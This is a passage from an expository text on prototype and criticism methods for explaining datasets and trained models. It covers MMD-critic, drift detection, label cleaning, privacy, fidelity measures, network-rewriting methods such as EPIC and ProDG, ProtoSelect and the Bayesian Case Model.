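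Babbar and colleagues use a coverage score, out of 100, to measure how well a set of prototypes represents the data. An example counts as covered if its similarity to any prototype exceeds a cutoff, and the score is the share of examples covered, averaged over all cutoffs. Each prototype's cutoff is a percentile of the examples' similarities to it, so any single prototype scores 50. By the same arithmetic, seven prototypes whose similarities were unrelated to one another would score 87.5, and the seven speech prototypes scored 87.1. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the prototypes were well chosen. Babbar and colleagues warn that too many prototypes can inflate the score, and advise also looking at the examples around each prototype.

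Doing this for the office and household pictures revealed some groups of neighbours that contained different objects in the same art style. The network had placed a drawing of one object close to a drawing of another, so it was unclear whether the prototype stood for an object or a style.

Babbar and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may not find every difference, and suggest correcting the differences found and then repeating the comparison. But repeating the comparison can't reveal anything that both datasets lack. If neither of two spaniel collections has any puppies, comparing them won't show that puppies are missing.

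### Data that change over time

The two datasets can also be earlier and later parts of the same stream, such as a shop's sales records from successive months. Concept drift is a change in the process that generates such data. *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) describes drift by comparing the prototypes from before and after it. Suppose one prototype is a customer who spends $20 every week, and three months later the closest prototype is a customer who spends $35 every two weeks. Comparing the two shows how spending changed, whereas an ordinary drift alarm would report only that something had changed.

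The prototypes explain a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. In *Explainable AI*, a set of slides on this work, Karolczak measures the distance between two records by the share of trees that sort them into different final groups. If only one of three trees puts two records in the same group, the distance between them is 2/3. Karolczak and Stefanowski then measure how far the prototypes have moved and how the sets of records around them have changed.

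They use these measures in a drift detector called RACE-P, which raises an alarm when the prototypes of different blocks of data differ more than expected if the data had not changed. In Karolczak's example in the software manual, an artificial stream of 100,000 records changes after 28,000, 52,000 and 70,000 records. RACE-P, working in blocks of 1,000, flagged each change in the block where it began and gave no false alarms. A manual is likely to show an example that works, but Karolczak and Stefanowski also report wider experiments in which RACE-P was competitive with two established detectors, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley.

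Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, recommends combining the measures with plots of the prototypes' values for each feature to find out which features have changed. He says this can help explain the causes of drift, but the plots show only which features changed, not why. In the shop example, they would show that spending per visit had risen, but not whether prices had gone up or different customers had started to come.

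If the forest keeps learning from the stream, its distances change along with the data, so a new prototype may partly reflect a change in the model. Stefanowski lists such interactions between data, model and explanation among the open problems. An analyst who cares only about the data can avoid this problem by keeping the same embedding throughout. A small group can also change without moving any of the prototypes, since prototypes represent the common cases.

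### What a criticism may turn out to be

A criticism in the spaniel folder might be a spaniel of a rare colour, which should stay as it is. It might also be a terrier filed under the wrong breed, which needs a new label, or one of a few puppies in a folder of adult dogs, which suggests collecting more puppy images. If it is a half-grey image that didn't finish downloading, it should be deleted or downloaded again.

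MMD-critic can't distinguish these cases, because its witness function uses only the similarities between examples. If none of the four pictures resembles anything else in the folder, all four get about the same value. Group size doesn't help either, since sixty nearly identical pictures of puppies would score no higher than sixty copies of an "image not available" notice.

Other measures of how unusual an example is have the same weakness. One of them, self-influence, is how much a model's error on an example increases when that example is left out of training. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) notes that both outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence, because the model can't learn enough about them from the rest of the data.

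Someone therefore has to look at each criticism, and often needs to know the subject well. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning collections of skin photographs, people judged separately whether a picture belonged in the collection, whether it nearly duplicated another, and whether its label was correct. The instructions advised experts to consult online atlases of skin diseases when unsure, since some diagnoses are rare or difficult. Without checking, an expert may mistake a correctly labelled photograph of a rare disease for a mislabelled photograph of a common one.

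### Choosing what to label or remove

Unusual examples can be especially worth labelling. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) uses the idea of criticisms to choose which pictures to label. It starts with some labelled pictures and a large unlabelled pool, in which many pictures belong to irrelevant classes. In each of eleven rounds, it picks 1,500 pictures for a person to label. It trains two models by different procedures and picks the pictures on which their predictions differ most, on the theory that the models agree about typical pictures and disagree about atypical ones. For the class "ship", the picks included kayaks and banana boats, which are much rarer in the data than ferries.

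One test of the method used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 40 of them relevant. A classifier trained on the pictures selected by the method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for the best rival method and 66.2% for random choice. The method had no advantage on an easier task with two relevant classes out of ten, where it scored 98.0% and the best rival 98.1%.

Atypical pictures are more likely to belong to irrelevant classes. When Kim, Khanna and Agiollo varied how atypical the chosen pictures were, the most atypical gave the highest accuracy, but the most typical gave the most usable labels. A team that mainly wants a large dataset may therefore do better with typical examples.

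The method still did better when 5% of the new labels were wrong, with 69.9% against 66.8% on the same CIFAR-100 task. However, Kim, Khanna and Agiollo chose the wrong labels at random, and real annotators probably mislabel a banana boat more often than a ferry. These results support labelling unusual examples in general, but they don't show that MMD-critic would choose equally useful ones, since it measures unusualness by distance from the prototypes.

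The evidence for removing unusual examples is weaker. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) compares three methods of finding wrong labels among 870,514 apps. One method alone flagged 264,694 apps, nearly a third of the total, but only 7,598, less than 1%, were flagged by all three. Neither removing suspected apps from the training data nor reversing the labels of those 7,598 improved predictions. The paper attributes this partly to the small number of apps on which the methods agreed, and partly to the useful information lost with the removed apps. The test set also contained wrong labels, which may have hidden some of the benefit of cleaning.

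*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues for removing more suspect examples, because missing a wrong label often does more harm than losing a correct example, especially in a large dataset where many examples are redundant. This is reasonable when the dataset has a hundred similar photographs of spaniels on lawns. The argument is weakest for criticisms, such as a photograph of a spaniel of a rare colour, because they are often the only examples of their kind.

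It is hard to measure how often cleaning methods flag such valid cases in real data, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) therefore plants errors in 5% to 40% of a set of photographs, mostly by changing their labels and sometimes by replacing the picture with an odd one. Researchers can then check whether a disproportionate number of the pictures flagged by mistake are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

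Relabelling an example preserves more information than removing it, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling may fail to correct an error or may introduce a new one. It is therefore sensible to keep the original labels and have someone who knows the subject check each criticism before it is relabelled or removed.

### Showing real records

Prototypes and criticisms are easy to inspect because they are real examples, but this also means they can expose private information. The mammograms that Babbar and colleagues display as prototypes are real patients' scans from a public research dataset, but a hospital that applied the method to its own files and circulated the results would show its patients' scans to anyone who read them.

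Criticisms probably pose a greater privacy risk than prototypes, because an unusual record is easier to connect with a person. In a shop's data, a typical customer's record could belong to any of several hundred people, but staff might recognise a bulk buyer from the purchases alone.

Some of Babbar and colleagues' other comparisons reveal less about individuals, although they weren't designed for privacy. The census prototypes are combinations of age, education and income that need not match any particular person. The loan prototypes are cluster averages, and the main figures for the 50 influential applicants are averages and totals. Averages are safer to publish than records, so if the records are sensitive, an analyst can publish averages and show the real examples only to people who already have access to the data.

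## How can prototypes and criticisms explain a model that is already trained?

Methods that explain a trained model with prototypes and criticisms differ in how much they use the model. The simplest method chooses the examples from the data alone, then records the model's outputs on them. Others choose the examples using the model's measure of similarity or its outputs, and the most elaborate rewrite a network's internal features as prototypes. None fully explains why a model treats an example as it does.

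### Running the model on examples chosen from the data

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of dogs by breed. An analyst chooses ten prototypes and ten criticisms from spaniel photographs that were not in the training set, because the classifier may have memorised the photographs it was trained on. The table shows invented results for these twenty photographs.

| Spaniel photographs | Number | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
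|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Criticisms: dogs in costume | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Criticisms: dogs in mid-leap | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Criticisms: black-and-white pictures | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The classifier gets four of the ten criticisms wrong but only one of the ten prototypes. It misclassifies two of the three dogs in costume, so costumes are a likely cause of its errors.

Twenty photographs are too few to confirm the suspicion, though. If five errors fell at random among them, at least four would fall on criticisms about 15% of the time. Two errors in three costume pictures are compatible with a true error rate between about 9% and 99%. The analyst also singled out costumes after seeing the results, and with three kinds of criticism, one will often look bad by chance. More criticisms would not solve this, because MMD-critic favours criticisms that differ from one another, so they aren't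 a fair sample of any group.

The next step is to find all the costume pictures and run the classifier on them. If it mislabelled 21 of 60 costume pictures and 47 of 940 others, the error rates would be 35% and 5%, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The costumes might still not be the cause, because people may photograph dogs in costume mostly indoors or from unusual angles. Pictures of the same dogs in the same places, with and without costumes, would help test this. The analyst should also check the labels of the misclassified criticisms, because the classifier may have been right.

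### Choosing examples by the model's own similarity

The embedding used to choose which pictures become criticisms can come from the classifier itself instead of an unrelated network. Poché and colleagues trace one version of this idea to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed measuring distance in a network's last hidden layer. Two pictures with identical values in this layer must get the same output, because the network computes the output from those values alone.

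But two photographs with very different values can also get the same output. Suppose the last hidden layer has only two numbers, and the score for "spaniel" is three times the first number and ignores the second. Photographs with the values (1, 0) and (1, 9) both score 3 but are 9 units apart. A selection method based on this distance could select one of them as a criticism even though the classifier gives both the same score.

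One remedy is to compare what each number contributes to the score. Both photographs have the contributions (3, 0), so the distance between them becomes zero. Poché and colleagues describe COLE, a method by Kenny and Keane that finds similar examples this way, using maps of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The method depends on accurate maps, and Poché and colleagues cite doubts about whether such maps capture a network's internal process. They also warn that the nearest example may have a different prediction from the input it is meant to explain, which would confuse a viewer.

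Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, select prototypes in the embedding space of networks pretrained on large image collections, without changing the networks. They divide each endoscopy image into 196 patches and cluster the patches of each class. The cluster centres serve as prototypes, and each can be displayed as the nearest real patch. Simple rules then classify new patches by whether their similarity to each prototype is low, medium or high. When the network had been trained on endoscopy images, these rules separated normal from abnormal images almost as well as two standard classifiers using the same features. The gap was larger when the network had been trained on ordinary photographs.

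These results suggest that a few prototypes can capture much of what the features encode about diseased tissue. The prototypes don't explain an existing classifier's decisions, because the rules are themselves the classifier. An "abnormal" prototype may also show healthy tissue or background, because every patch of an abnormal image in the classification datasets counts as abnormal. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge this problem and use outlines of the diseased area where they have them.

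### Similarity in a random forest

A random forest provides a measure of similarity between two records, which is the share of trees in which they reach the same final group, or leaf. The distance that Karolczak used for drifting data is one minus this similarity. The similarity suits tables that mix numbers with categories, because the trees test one column at a time. Columns that the forest rarely uses have little effect on it. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) uses this similarity to choose prototypes.

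The method looks in each class for a record whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to that class and whose most distant records mostly don't. If some members of the class are too unlike this prototype, the method splits the class in two with k-medoids and finds a prototype for each part. It repeats this until every record is close enough to a prototype of its class.

Tan, Hooker and Wells tested their prototypes in a nearest-prototype classifier. On a diabetes dataset, two prototypes gave an accuracy of 72%. A rival method reached 76%, but it kept all 461 training records as prototypes. On a dataset of glass samples with six classes, their method reached at most 47% accuracy with 18 prototypes. The rival method reached 70% using the same forest similarity, but it needed 119 of the 128 training records as prototypes. The similarity measure therefore did distinguish the types of glass, but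 a few examples were not enough to convey it.

*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer similarity called RF-GAP, which is tied more closely to the forest's predictions. A forest trains each tree on records drawn at random with replacement, so a tree may use some records several times and others not at all. To explain the prediction for a record x, RF-GAP uses only the trees that did not train on x. In each of these trees, it divides one unit of weight equally among the training records in x's leaf, counting a record twice if it was drawn twice. A training record's similarity to x is its average weight over these trees.

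Suppose there are three such trees, and x's leaves in them hold 4, 5 and 2 training records. If another record, y, appears once in each of the first two leaves and not in the third, its weight is (1/4 + 1/5 + 0)/3, or 0.15. The older similarity would be 2/3 regardless of how many records the leaves held. RF-GAP weights sum to 1, and summing them within each class effectively recovers the forest's prediction. So it is almost literally true that a forest classifies a new record like certain past cases.

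However, the forest spreads this weight over many records, and a short list of prototypes may account for little of it. An analyst could report the share of a prediction's weight that belongs to the prototypes shown. If that share is only 5%, the prototypes illustrate the class but contribute little to the prediction.

Yampolsky and colleagues choose prototypes by RF-GAP similarity, then find criticisms with the witness function from MMD-critic. They keep the function's sign, so they select only records that the prototypes under-represent. But RF-GAP isn't the kind of kernel that MMD assumes. Its formula gives a training record zero similarity to itself, and x's similarity to y can differ from y's similarity to x because their leaves may differ in size. The scores can still rank candidates, but they no longer measure the difference between the data and prototype distributions, as they do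 in MMD-critic. *A-PETE* (2024) also automates prototype selection for tree ensembles, using a specialised distance and a modified form of k-medoids.

### Choosing examples by the model's outputs

Two records can be close in any of these spaces and still get different outputs, which is a particular problem for models that predict quantities. M-PEER, which Miranda Filho (2023), in *Explaining Regression Models Predictions*, describes in detail, therefore uses the outputs when it chooses prototypes. It searches for a set that does well on three measures:

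- Fidelity is the squared difference between the model's output for a record and its output for the prototype that represents the record. M-PEER takes the median over all records.
- Stability is the distance between the features of a record and those of its prototype, again as a median.
- Error compares the original model with a second model of the same type trained only on the prototypes. It is the root mean squared difference between their outputs.

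All three should be as low as possible. Suppose a model values a house at $300,000. If the house's prototype is a similar house that the model values at $310,000, both fidelity and stability are good. If the model instead values the prototype at $400,000, stability is still good but fidelity is poor. Because fidelity and stability are medians, nearly half of the records could be far from their prototypes without affecting either. The error measure partly makes up for this because it covers every record.

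M-PEER uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for prototypes. It starts with 300 random sets of training records, combines good sets, occasionally swaps in a new record, and repeats this for 75 generations. It keeps sets that no other set beats on every measure, and finally picks the one with the best combination of fidelity and stability. Miranda Filho asked for five or ten prototypes, citing research that people can hold about seven items in working memory.

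He tested M-PEER on random forests of ten trees, using 25 datasets. Compared with ProtoDash, M-PEER improved the combined fidelity and stability score by 12% on average and reduced the error by 17%. The comparison favours M-PEER because M-PEER optimises the measures used in the test, whereas ProtoDash doesn't use the model's outputs. On the smallest datasets, the best of 22,500 random sets had a better combined score than M-PEER's set.

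The errors were also large in absolute terms. Miranda Filho rescaled every output to have a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 or less. The version of M-PEER that optimises all three measures had an error above 0.9 on seven of the 25 datasets with five prototypes, but on only two with ten. A few real cases may still help a person follow the model's behaviour on those datasets, but they aren't enough to reproduce the model.

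A search that minimised only the error usually found prototypes that reproduced the model better but represented individual records worse. With ten prototypes on the compactiv dataset, its error was 0.40, compared with 0.73 for M-PEER, but its combined fidelity and stability score was worse, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. The prototypes that best reproduce a model are therefore not necessarily the best ones to show beside a prediction.

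When M-PEER explains a new prediction, it picks the prototype that is closest in both features and output. This avoids confusing users with a similar house that has a very different valuation. But it also makes the model look more consistent than it may be, because it tends to leave out similar houses that the model values differently, which an analyst looking for errors would want to see. HuMiE, a later method in the same dissertation, arranges prototypes in a tree of subgroups and adds information about features. Its prototypes had better fidelity than M-PEER's.

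### Measuring fidelity

For a classifier, a simple measure of fidelity is the share of inputs for which a nearest-prototype rule gives the same label as the model:

fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where f is the model, g is the prototype rule, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. The correct labels don't appear in the formula. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A prototype rule that labels all 100 correctly has a fidelity of only 90%, and it reproduces none of the model's ten errors, which are probably what the analyst most wants to understand. It is therefore useful to report agreement on the model's errors separately.

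Tan, Hooker and Wells scored their prototypes against the correct labels, as did Yampolsky and colleagues. This test measures how well the prototypes describe the classes, but it gives only indirect evidence about the forest. A prototype-based rule that scored higher than the forest would have to disagree with it on some cases.

Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a model labels 90% of patients "healthy", a rule that labels everyone healthy has 90% fidelity without any useful prototypes.

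Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, argue that high fidelity is not enough. Their method compresses the features of a trained image network into a few concepts, then uses MMD-critic to pick training images that illustrate each one. To measure fidelity, they rebuild the features from the concepts, pass them through the rest of the network and compare the predictions with the original ones. They also measure coherence, which is how consistent the concept explanations are with the network's predictions, and combine it with fidelity into one score. The extra measure is worthwhile, but a single score can hide which of the two is low. Neither measure tests whether a person would recognise the concept from the chosen images.

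### Rewriting a network's features as prototypes

Fidelity would be perfect if the prototypes were another way of writing the network's own calculation. Several methods for image classifiers attempt this, relying on a common design in which the backbone turns a picture into a grid of feature lists, one for each region. Each position in these lists is called a channel. The network averages the lists over the grid, and its last layer multiplies the average by each class's weights to get that class's score.

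Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split each class's weights into a few prototypes that add up to those weights. They first use non-negative matrix factorisation to find recurring parts in the features of the class's training images. This technique approximates each region's features as a sum of a few patterns with no negative numbers, and the patterns often correspond to parts such as a head or a wing. They then scale the patterns to match the class's weights as closely as possible, and divide the remainder, or residual, among the prototypes so that each share highlights roughly the same regions of the images as the pattern it joins.

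Suppose the weights for a bird species are (3, 1, −2), and the three channels respond to a striped head, a long tail and an orange beak. The method finds a head pattern (1, 0, 0) and a tail pattern (0, 1, 0), and scales them by 3 and 1. This leaves a residual of (0, 0, −2), because an orange beak counts against the species. Adding half of the residual to each scaled pattern gives the prototypes (3, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). A picture with average features (1, 1, 1) scores 4 with the scaled patterns alone and 2 with the full weights. If another species scores 3, the residual changes which of the two species scores higher, but a viewer who sees a highlighted head and tail would not know that the beak was the reason.

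The network's calculation doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same. Tan, Zhou and Chen ran three networks on ImageNet with and without the residual to measure how much of this accuracy came from the initial patterns.

| Network | Accuracy with 3 patterns per class | Accuracy with 10 patterns per class | Accuracy with the residual added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4% | 28.4% | 75.1% |
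| ViT-Base | 50.8% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
| CoC-Tiny | 45.1% | 54.3% | 71.9% |

For ResNet-34, three patterns per class do far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but most of the accuracy depends on the residual. Tan, Zhou and Chen see this as evidence that their refinement step makes the prototypes better at telling classes apart. It also means that the recognisable parts alone don't explain well how the network distinguishes classes. The exact sum isn't evidence of a good explanation, because infinitely many sets of lists add up to the same weights, including sets with no visual meaning.

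The refined prototypes highlighted body parts fairly reliably. On CUB-200-2011, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 62.3% of them marked the same body part across different pictures with a ResNet-34 network. The best earlier part-prototype network scored 53.3%. The refined prototypes were also more stable when the images contained noise, at 79.5% compared with 66.3%. These scores only measure where a prototype responds, so a viewer can still misjudge which feature of a consistently marked region matters.

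*Prototypical concept-based explanations* don't change the network. Dreyer, Achtibat, Samek and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, and Lapuschkin (2024) presents it in the slides *From Concepts to Prototypes*. For each image, the method first calculates how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction. These contributions, called relevances, leave out features that are active but don't affect the prediction, much as COLE does. The method then groups the images of a class by their relevances, using a statistical model that describes the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The prototype of each group is a typical combination of features, not a part of an image.

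The prototypes can reveal different ways in which a network recognises the same class. Lapuschkin shows eight prototypes for the class "hen", and finds groups of mislabelled images in the ImageNet classes "lacewing" and "tiger cat". The method can also compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype. The prediction for one picture of a space shuttle was fairly typical but relied more than usual on features for dust clouds and fire. The method doesn't change the network or its accuracy, so the prototypes need other tests. Lapuschkin lists faithfulness, stability, sparseness and how well the prototypes cover held-out images. He adds that the method works poorly on small datasets and that its use beyond images is largely unexplored.

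In an ordinary network, a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, so the images that activate it most may have little in common. To separate these responses, *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) multiplies every region's feature list by a matrix U just before the averaging step, and multiplies the last layer's weights by the inverse of U. The two changes cancel out, so the scores stay the same.

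For example, a region with the features (3, 4) and class weights (2, 1) contributes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A suitable rotation turns the features into (0, 5) and the weights into (1, 2). The contribution is still 10, but the region now activates only one channel. EPIC measures this as purity, which is a channel's value divided by the length of the feature vector at the place where that channel is most active. Here, the purity of the second channel rises from 4/5 to 1.

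EPIC adjusts only U, not the backbone. For each channel, it collects the 100 training images that activate the channel most and changes U to increase their purity. It repeats this with fewer images until five remain, which become the channel's prototypes. To explain a prediction, it shows the channels that contributed most to the winning class, with their prototypes. It ignores negative contributions, so it would leave out an orange beak that counted against a species.

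A ResNet-50 network's accuracy on ImageNet was 80.8% both before and after EPIC's change. InfoDisent, a related method that alters and retrains the last layer, reduced it to 67.8%. Keeping the accuracy is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are good, because any invertible matrix would keep it, even a random one. In a study by Borycki and colleagues, people who saw EPIC's explanations did only slightly better than chance at picking the class the model had chosen. EPIC also requires a network that averages its features and then applies a single layer of weights.

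*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation but generates its prototypes with FLUX, a text-to-image model, so it needs no photographs from the training set. It first generates images from the class names and finds, for each channel, the name whose images give the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting the numerical form of this prompt to increase the purity further and changing the matrix. Two penalties keep the prompt close to the original name and make the images for a channel differ from one another.

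ProDG also leaves accuracy unchanged, at 80.8% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Images generated for the same channel had an average difference of at least 0.61 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (identical images score 0), so the generator was not producing the same picture repeatedly. But unrelated pictures would also score highly, so a high score doesn't show that the images share the feature the channel responds to.

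### Right label, unknown reason

The central weakness of all these methods is that a model may agree with a prototype's label for a reason the prototype doesn't show. For example, one classifier might distinguish spaniels from terriers by the shape of their ears, and another by whether there is grass in the picture. If 95 of 100 test photographs show either a spaniel on grass or a terrier on pavement, both classifiers can label those 95 correctly. The prototypes are typical pictures, so they very likely come from the same 95. If a nearest-prototype rule also labels these photographs correctly, its fidelity is at least 95% for both classifiers, even though they rely on different features.

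The other five photographs show spaniels on sofas and terriers on lawns. They are good candidates for criticisms, and running both classifiers on them shows how the classifiers differ. Criticisms are more informative than prototypes here because they separate features that usually occur together. This works only if the data contain such pictures.

Even when prototypes are chosen by looking inside the network, a viewer can misjudge which features the model uses. A channel that responds to floppy ears on grass can have a purity of 1, because purity measures only whether other channels are active in the same region. All five of its prototypes would then show both ears and grass, and a viewer would probably conclude that the channel responds to ears alone. Forests have a similar problem. Two loan applicants may reach the same leaf because of their income, while a person comparing their records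 notices that they have the same occupation.

The direct way to test an explanation is to change one feature and see whether the model's output changes. The FunnyBirds benchmark allows this because researchers can remove individual parts from its computer-generated birds. Borycki and colleagues report that EPIC matched the best result among the methods they compared on ResNet-50. This result is better evidence than unchanged accuracy that EPIC's explanations identify parts that matter to the model, but artificial birds have few of the accidental regularities found in real photographs.

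Researchers could use generated images for this kind of test, showing the same spaniel on grass and on a sofa, including combinations missing from the data. ProDG instead searches for images that strongly activate a channel, but the variety of these images may sometimes separate features that always occur together in the training set. If a channel stayed active for spaniels in many settings, grass would be a less likely explanation for the activation.

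Overall, though, generated prototypes probably make the weakness worse. For the classifier that used car reflectors to recognise a bird, real training images that activate the relevant channel would show the reflectors. ProDG starts from class names and penalises large departures from them, so if the bird's name were the best starting point, FLUX would probably draw the bird in a natural setting. That image would look more convincing but reveal less about what the classifier uses. Poché and colleagues leave generated examples out of their survey partly because such examples use one model to explain another, which makes it hard to tell which model produced what appears in the picture.

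Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that ProDG may fail when a concept is unfamiliar to the image generator, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. This limits its use in medicine, where privacy makes data-free prototypes most attractive, because someone would have to train the generator on medical images. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis show how to check the output of such a generator by comparing synthetic endoscopy images with prototypes from real tissue and identifying the prototypes that the generator overuses or fails to reproduce. A hospital could run this check with its own images before sharing any generated prototypes, but an outside analyst without real images could not.

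## How does a classifier built from selected examples work?

A nearest-prototype classifier gives each new input the label of its most similar prototype. With a distance in place of a kernel score, the label of an input x is

ĉ(x) = arg min_l min_{z∈P_l} d(x, z),

where P_l is the set of prototypes for class l and d is the distance. If the sets contain every training example, this is the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule.

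The model consists of a list of prototypes and a distance measure, so anyone who has both can work out a prediction by hand, name the prototype responsible for it, and calculate which labels would change without that prototype. This requires a distance measure that a person can follow, such as the straight-line distance between two rows of a small table, which takes a minute to compute with a calculator. If the measure compares embeddings from a neural network, a person can still see that the closest prototype was, for example, a particular photo of a spaniel, but not why it was the closest.

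### ProtoSelect

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, proposed a way to choose the list, now usually called ProtoSelect. It imagines a ball of fixed radius around every candidate. A good prototype for spaniels has many spaniels inside its ball and few dogs of other breeds. ProtoSelect looks for the prototypes that minimise

Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes).

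Here ξᵢ is 1 if example i has no prototype of its own class within the radius, and 0 otherwise. ηᵢ is the number of prototypes of other classes within the radius of example i. The last term adds λ for each prototype.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search. Each step adds the candidate with the largest gain. A candidate's gain is the number of examples it newly covers, minus the number it wrongly covers, minus λ. The search stops when no candidate has a positive gain. Exact solutions may now be practical for moderate datasets, because *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that solvers for such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

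Suppose seven dogs are described only by ear length. The two terriers have ears of 5 and 6 cm, and the five spaniels have ears of 7, 10, 13, 14 and 15 cm. Each ball has a radius of 1.5 cm. With λ = 1/7, the search first picks the 14 cm spaniel, which covers three spaniels for a gain of 3 − 1/7. It then picks the 5 cm terrier, which covers both terriers. The 6 cm terrier also covers both, but its ball contains the 7 cm spaniel, so its gain is lower by 1. The search picks the 10 cm spaniel last, and it covers only itself. The 7 cm spaniel never becomes a prototype because its ball contains a terrier, which cancels the benefit of covering itself.

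| Charge λ | Prototypes | Dogs left uncovered | Objective | Label for a new dog with 9 cm ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | Spaniels of 14 and 10 cm, terrier of 5 cm | 1 | 1.43 | Spaniel |
| 1.5 | Spaniel of 14 cm, terrier of 5 cm | 2 | 5.00 | Terrier |
| 2.5 | Spaniel of 14 cm | 4 | 6.50 | Spaniel |

Raising the charge to 1.5 removes the 10 cm spaniel from the prototypes, because covering one dog is now worth less than the charge. The classifier still labels that dog correctly, because the dog is 4 cm from the remaining spaniel prototype and 5 cm from the terrier. But a new dog with 9 cm ears is now closer to the terrier. At a charge of 2.5, the terriers lose their only prototype, and the classifier labels every dog a spaniel.

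Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so that the penalty for adding prototypes only breaks ties. The choice of prototypes then depends mostly on the radius. With a radius of 4.5 cm, for instance, the ball around the 14 cm spaniel would include the 10 cm one. Seldon's *ProtoSelect*, the documentation for a current software version, describes choosing the radius by cross-validation. It also warns that the search ignores a candidate's own label, so a picture labelled "terrier" can become a prototype for spaniels. An analyst who finds such a prototype should check whether its label is wrong.

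Condensation methods, which date from the 1960s, shrink a training set to a small subset that still classifies the training data well. They tend to keep examples near the boundary between classes, whereas ProtoSelect, as Bien and Tibshirani point out, keeps examples from the most uniform regions. A spaniel that looks almost like a terrier may help to place the boundary between the two breeds, but it would be a poor example for showing a newcomer what spaniels look like.

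### Accuracy on handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani tested ProtoSelect on the USPS digits, 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images taken from postal codes. Its lowest test error was 2.49%, compared with 3.09% for the nearest-neighbour rule with all the training images, a difference of about 12 test images. They acknowledge that the 2.49% figure is optimistic because they chose the best radius after seeing the test errors.

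The method selected only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1 as prototypes, because people write 1 in much the same way. It selected 493 of the 1,194 images of 0. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 images of 1 and only four of other digits.

The most accurate list had 3,372 prototypes, too many for a person to read. After the first 458, each new prototype covered only itself. A penalty above 1 for each prototype would have excluded the last 2,914, but the test error kept falling as the penalty fell. The most accurate classifier on these digits was therefore close to the full nearest-neighbour rule, and a list short enough to inspect was less accurate.

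The MMD-critic paper used the same digits to compare its prototypes with those from ProtoSelect and k-medoids. According to the pages that Jitkrittum reproduces, MMD-critic's error was similar to or lower than the other methods' errors, and its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes. All the methods worked from raw pixels, so their errors aren't comparable with Bien and Tibshirani's 2.49%, which relied on a distance measure that allows for slant and thickness.

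In this experiment, the global version of MMD-critic uses the ordinary Gaussian kernel, while the local version also takes the class labels into account. According to the published paper, the global version did better "by a small margin". One of the NeurIPS reviewers wrote that the local version beat the baselines, mainly with fewer than 1,000 prototypes. This is consistent with the paper, because the reviewer was comparing the local version with the other methods, not with the global version.

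Another reviewer asked whether the local kernel needs the labels of the test images. It does, and a classifier given those labels would always be right, because a test image would have zero similarity to every prototype of the wrong class. According to a footnote in the published paper, the test therefore used the global kernel to classify new images, whichever kernel had selected the prototypes. This makes the comparison of the two selections fair, and the result suggests that the labels added little to MMD-critic's choice of prototypes.

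### The Bayesian Case Model

ProtoSelect compares whole examples, so every feature used to calculate distance affects the result. The Bayesian Case Model gives each prototype its own list of features that matter. To illustrate why this helps, Kim, Rudin and Shah give the example that someone who shares your taste in horror is a good guide to horror films, even if you like different cartoons.

The model describes how the data could have arisen. Each cluster has a prototype and a set of important features. To generate an example, the model first draws the example's mixture weights, the shares it takes from each cluster. For each feature, the model then uses these weights to pick a cluster and draws a value. If the feature is important in that cluster, the value usually matches the prototype's. Otherwise, all values are equally likely in advance.

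In one example, the clusters consist of cartoon faces, and the first cluster's important features are a green colour and a square shape. For each important feature, the settings give the prototype's value a weight of 51 and every other value a weight of 1. If there were three possible colours, a face drawn from this cluster would be green about 96% of the time (51/53). Eye shape doesn't matter in this cluster, so every eye shape would be equally likely.

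Fitting the model reverses this process. The program starts with random cluster assignments, then repeatedly redraws the assignments, prototypes and important features, each based on the current values of the others. In a collection of recipes, it found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato. A reader can remember the three ingredients and see from the complete recipe how they go together.

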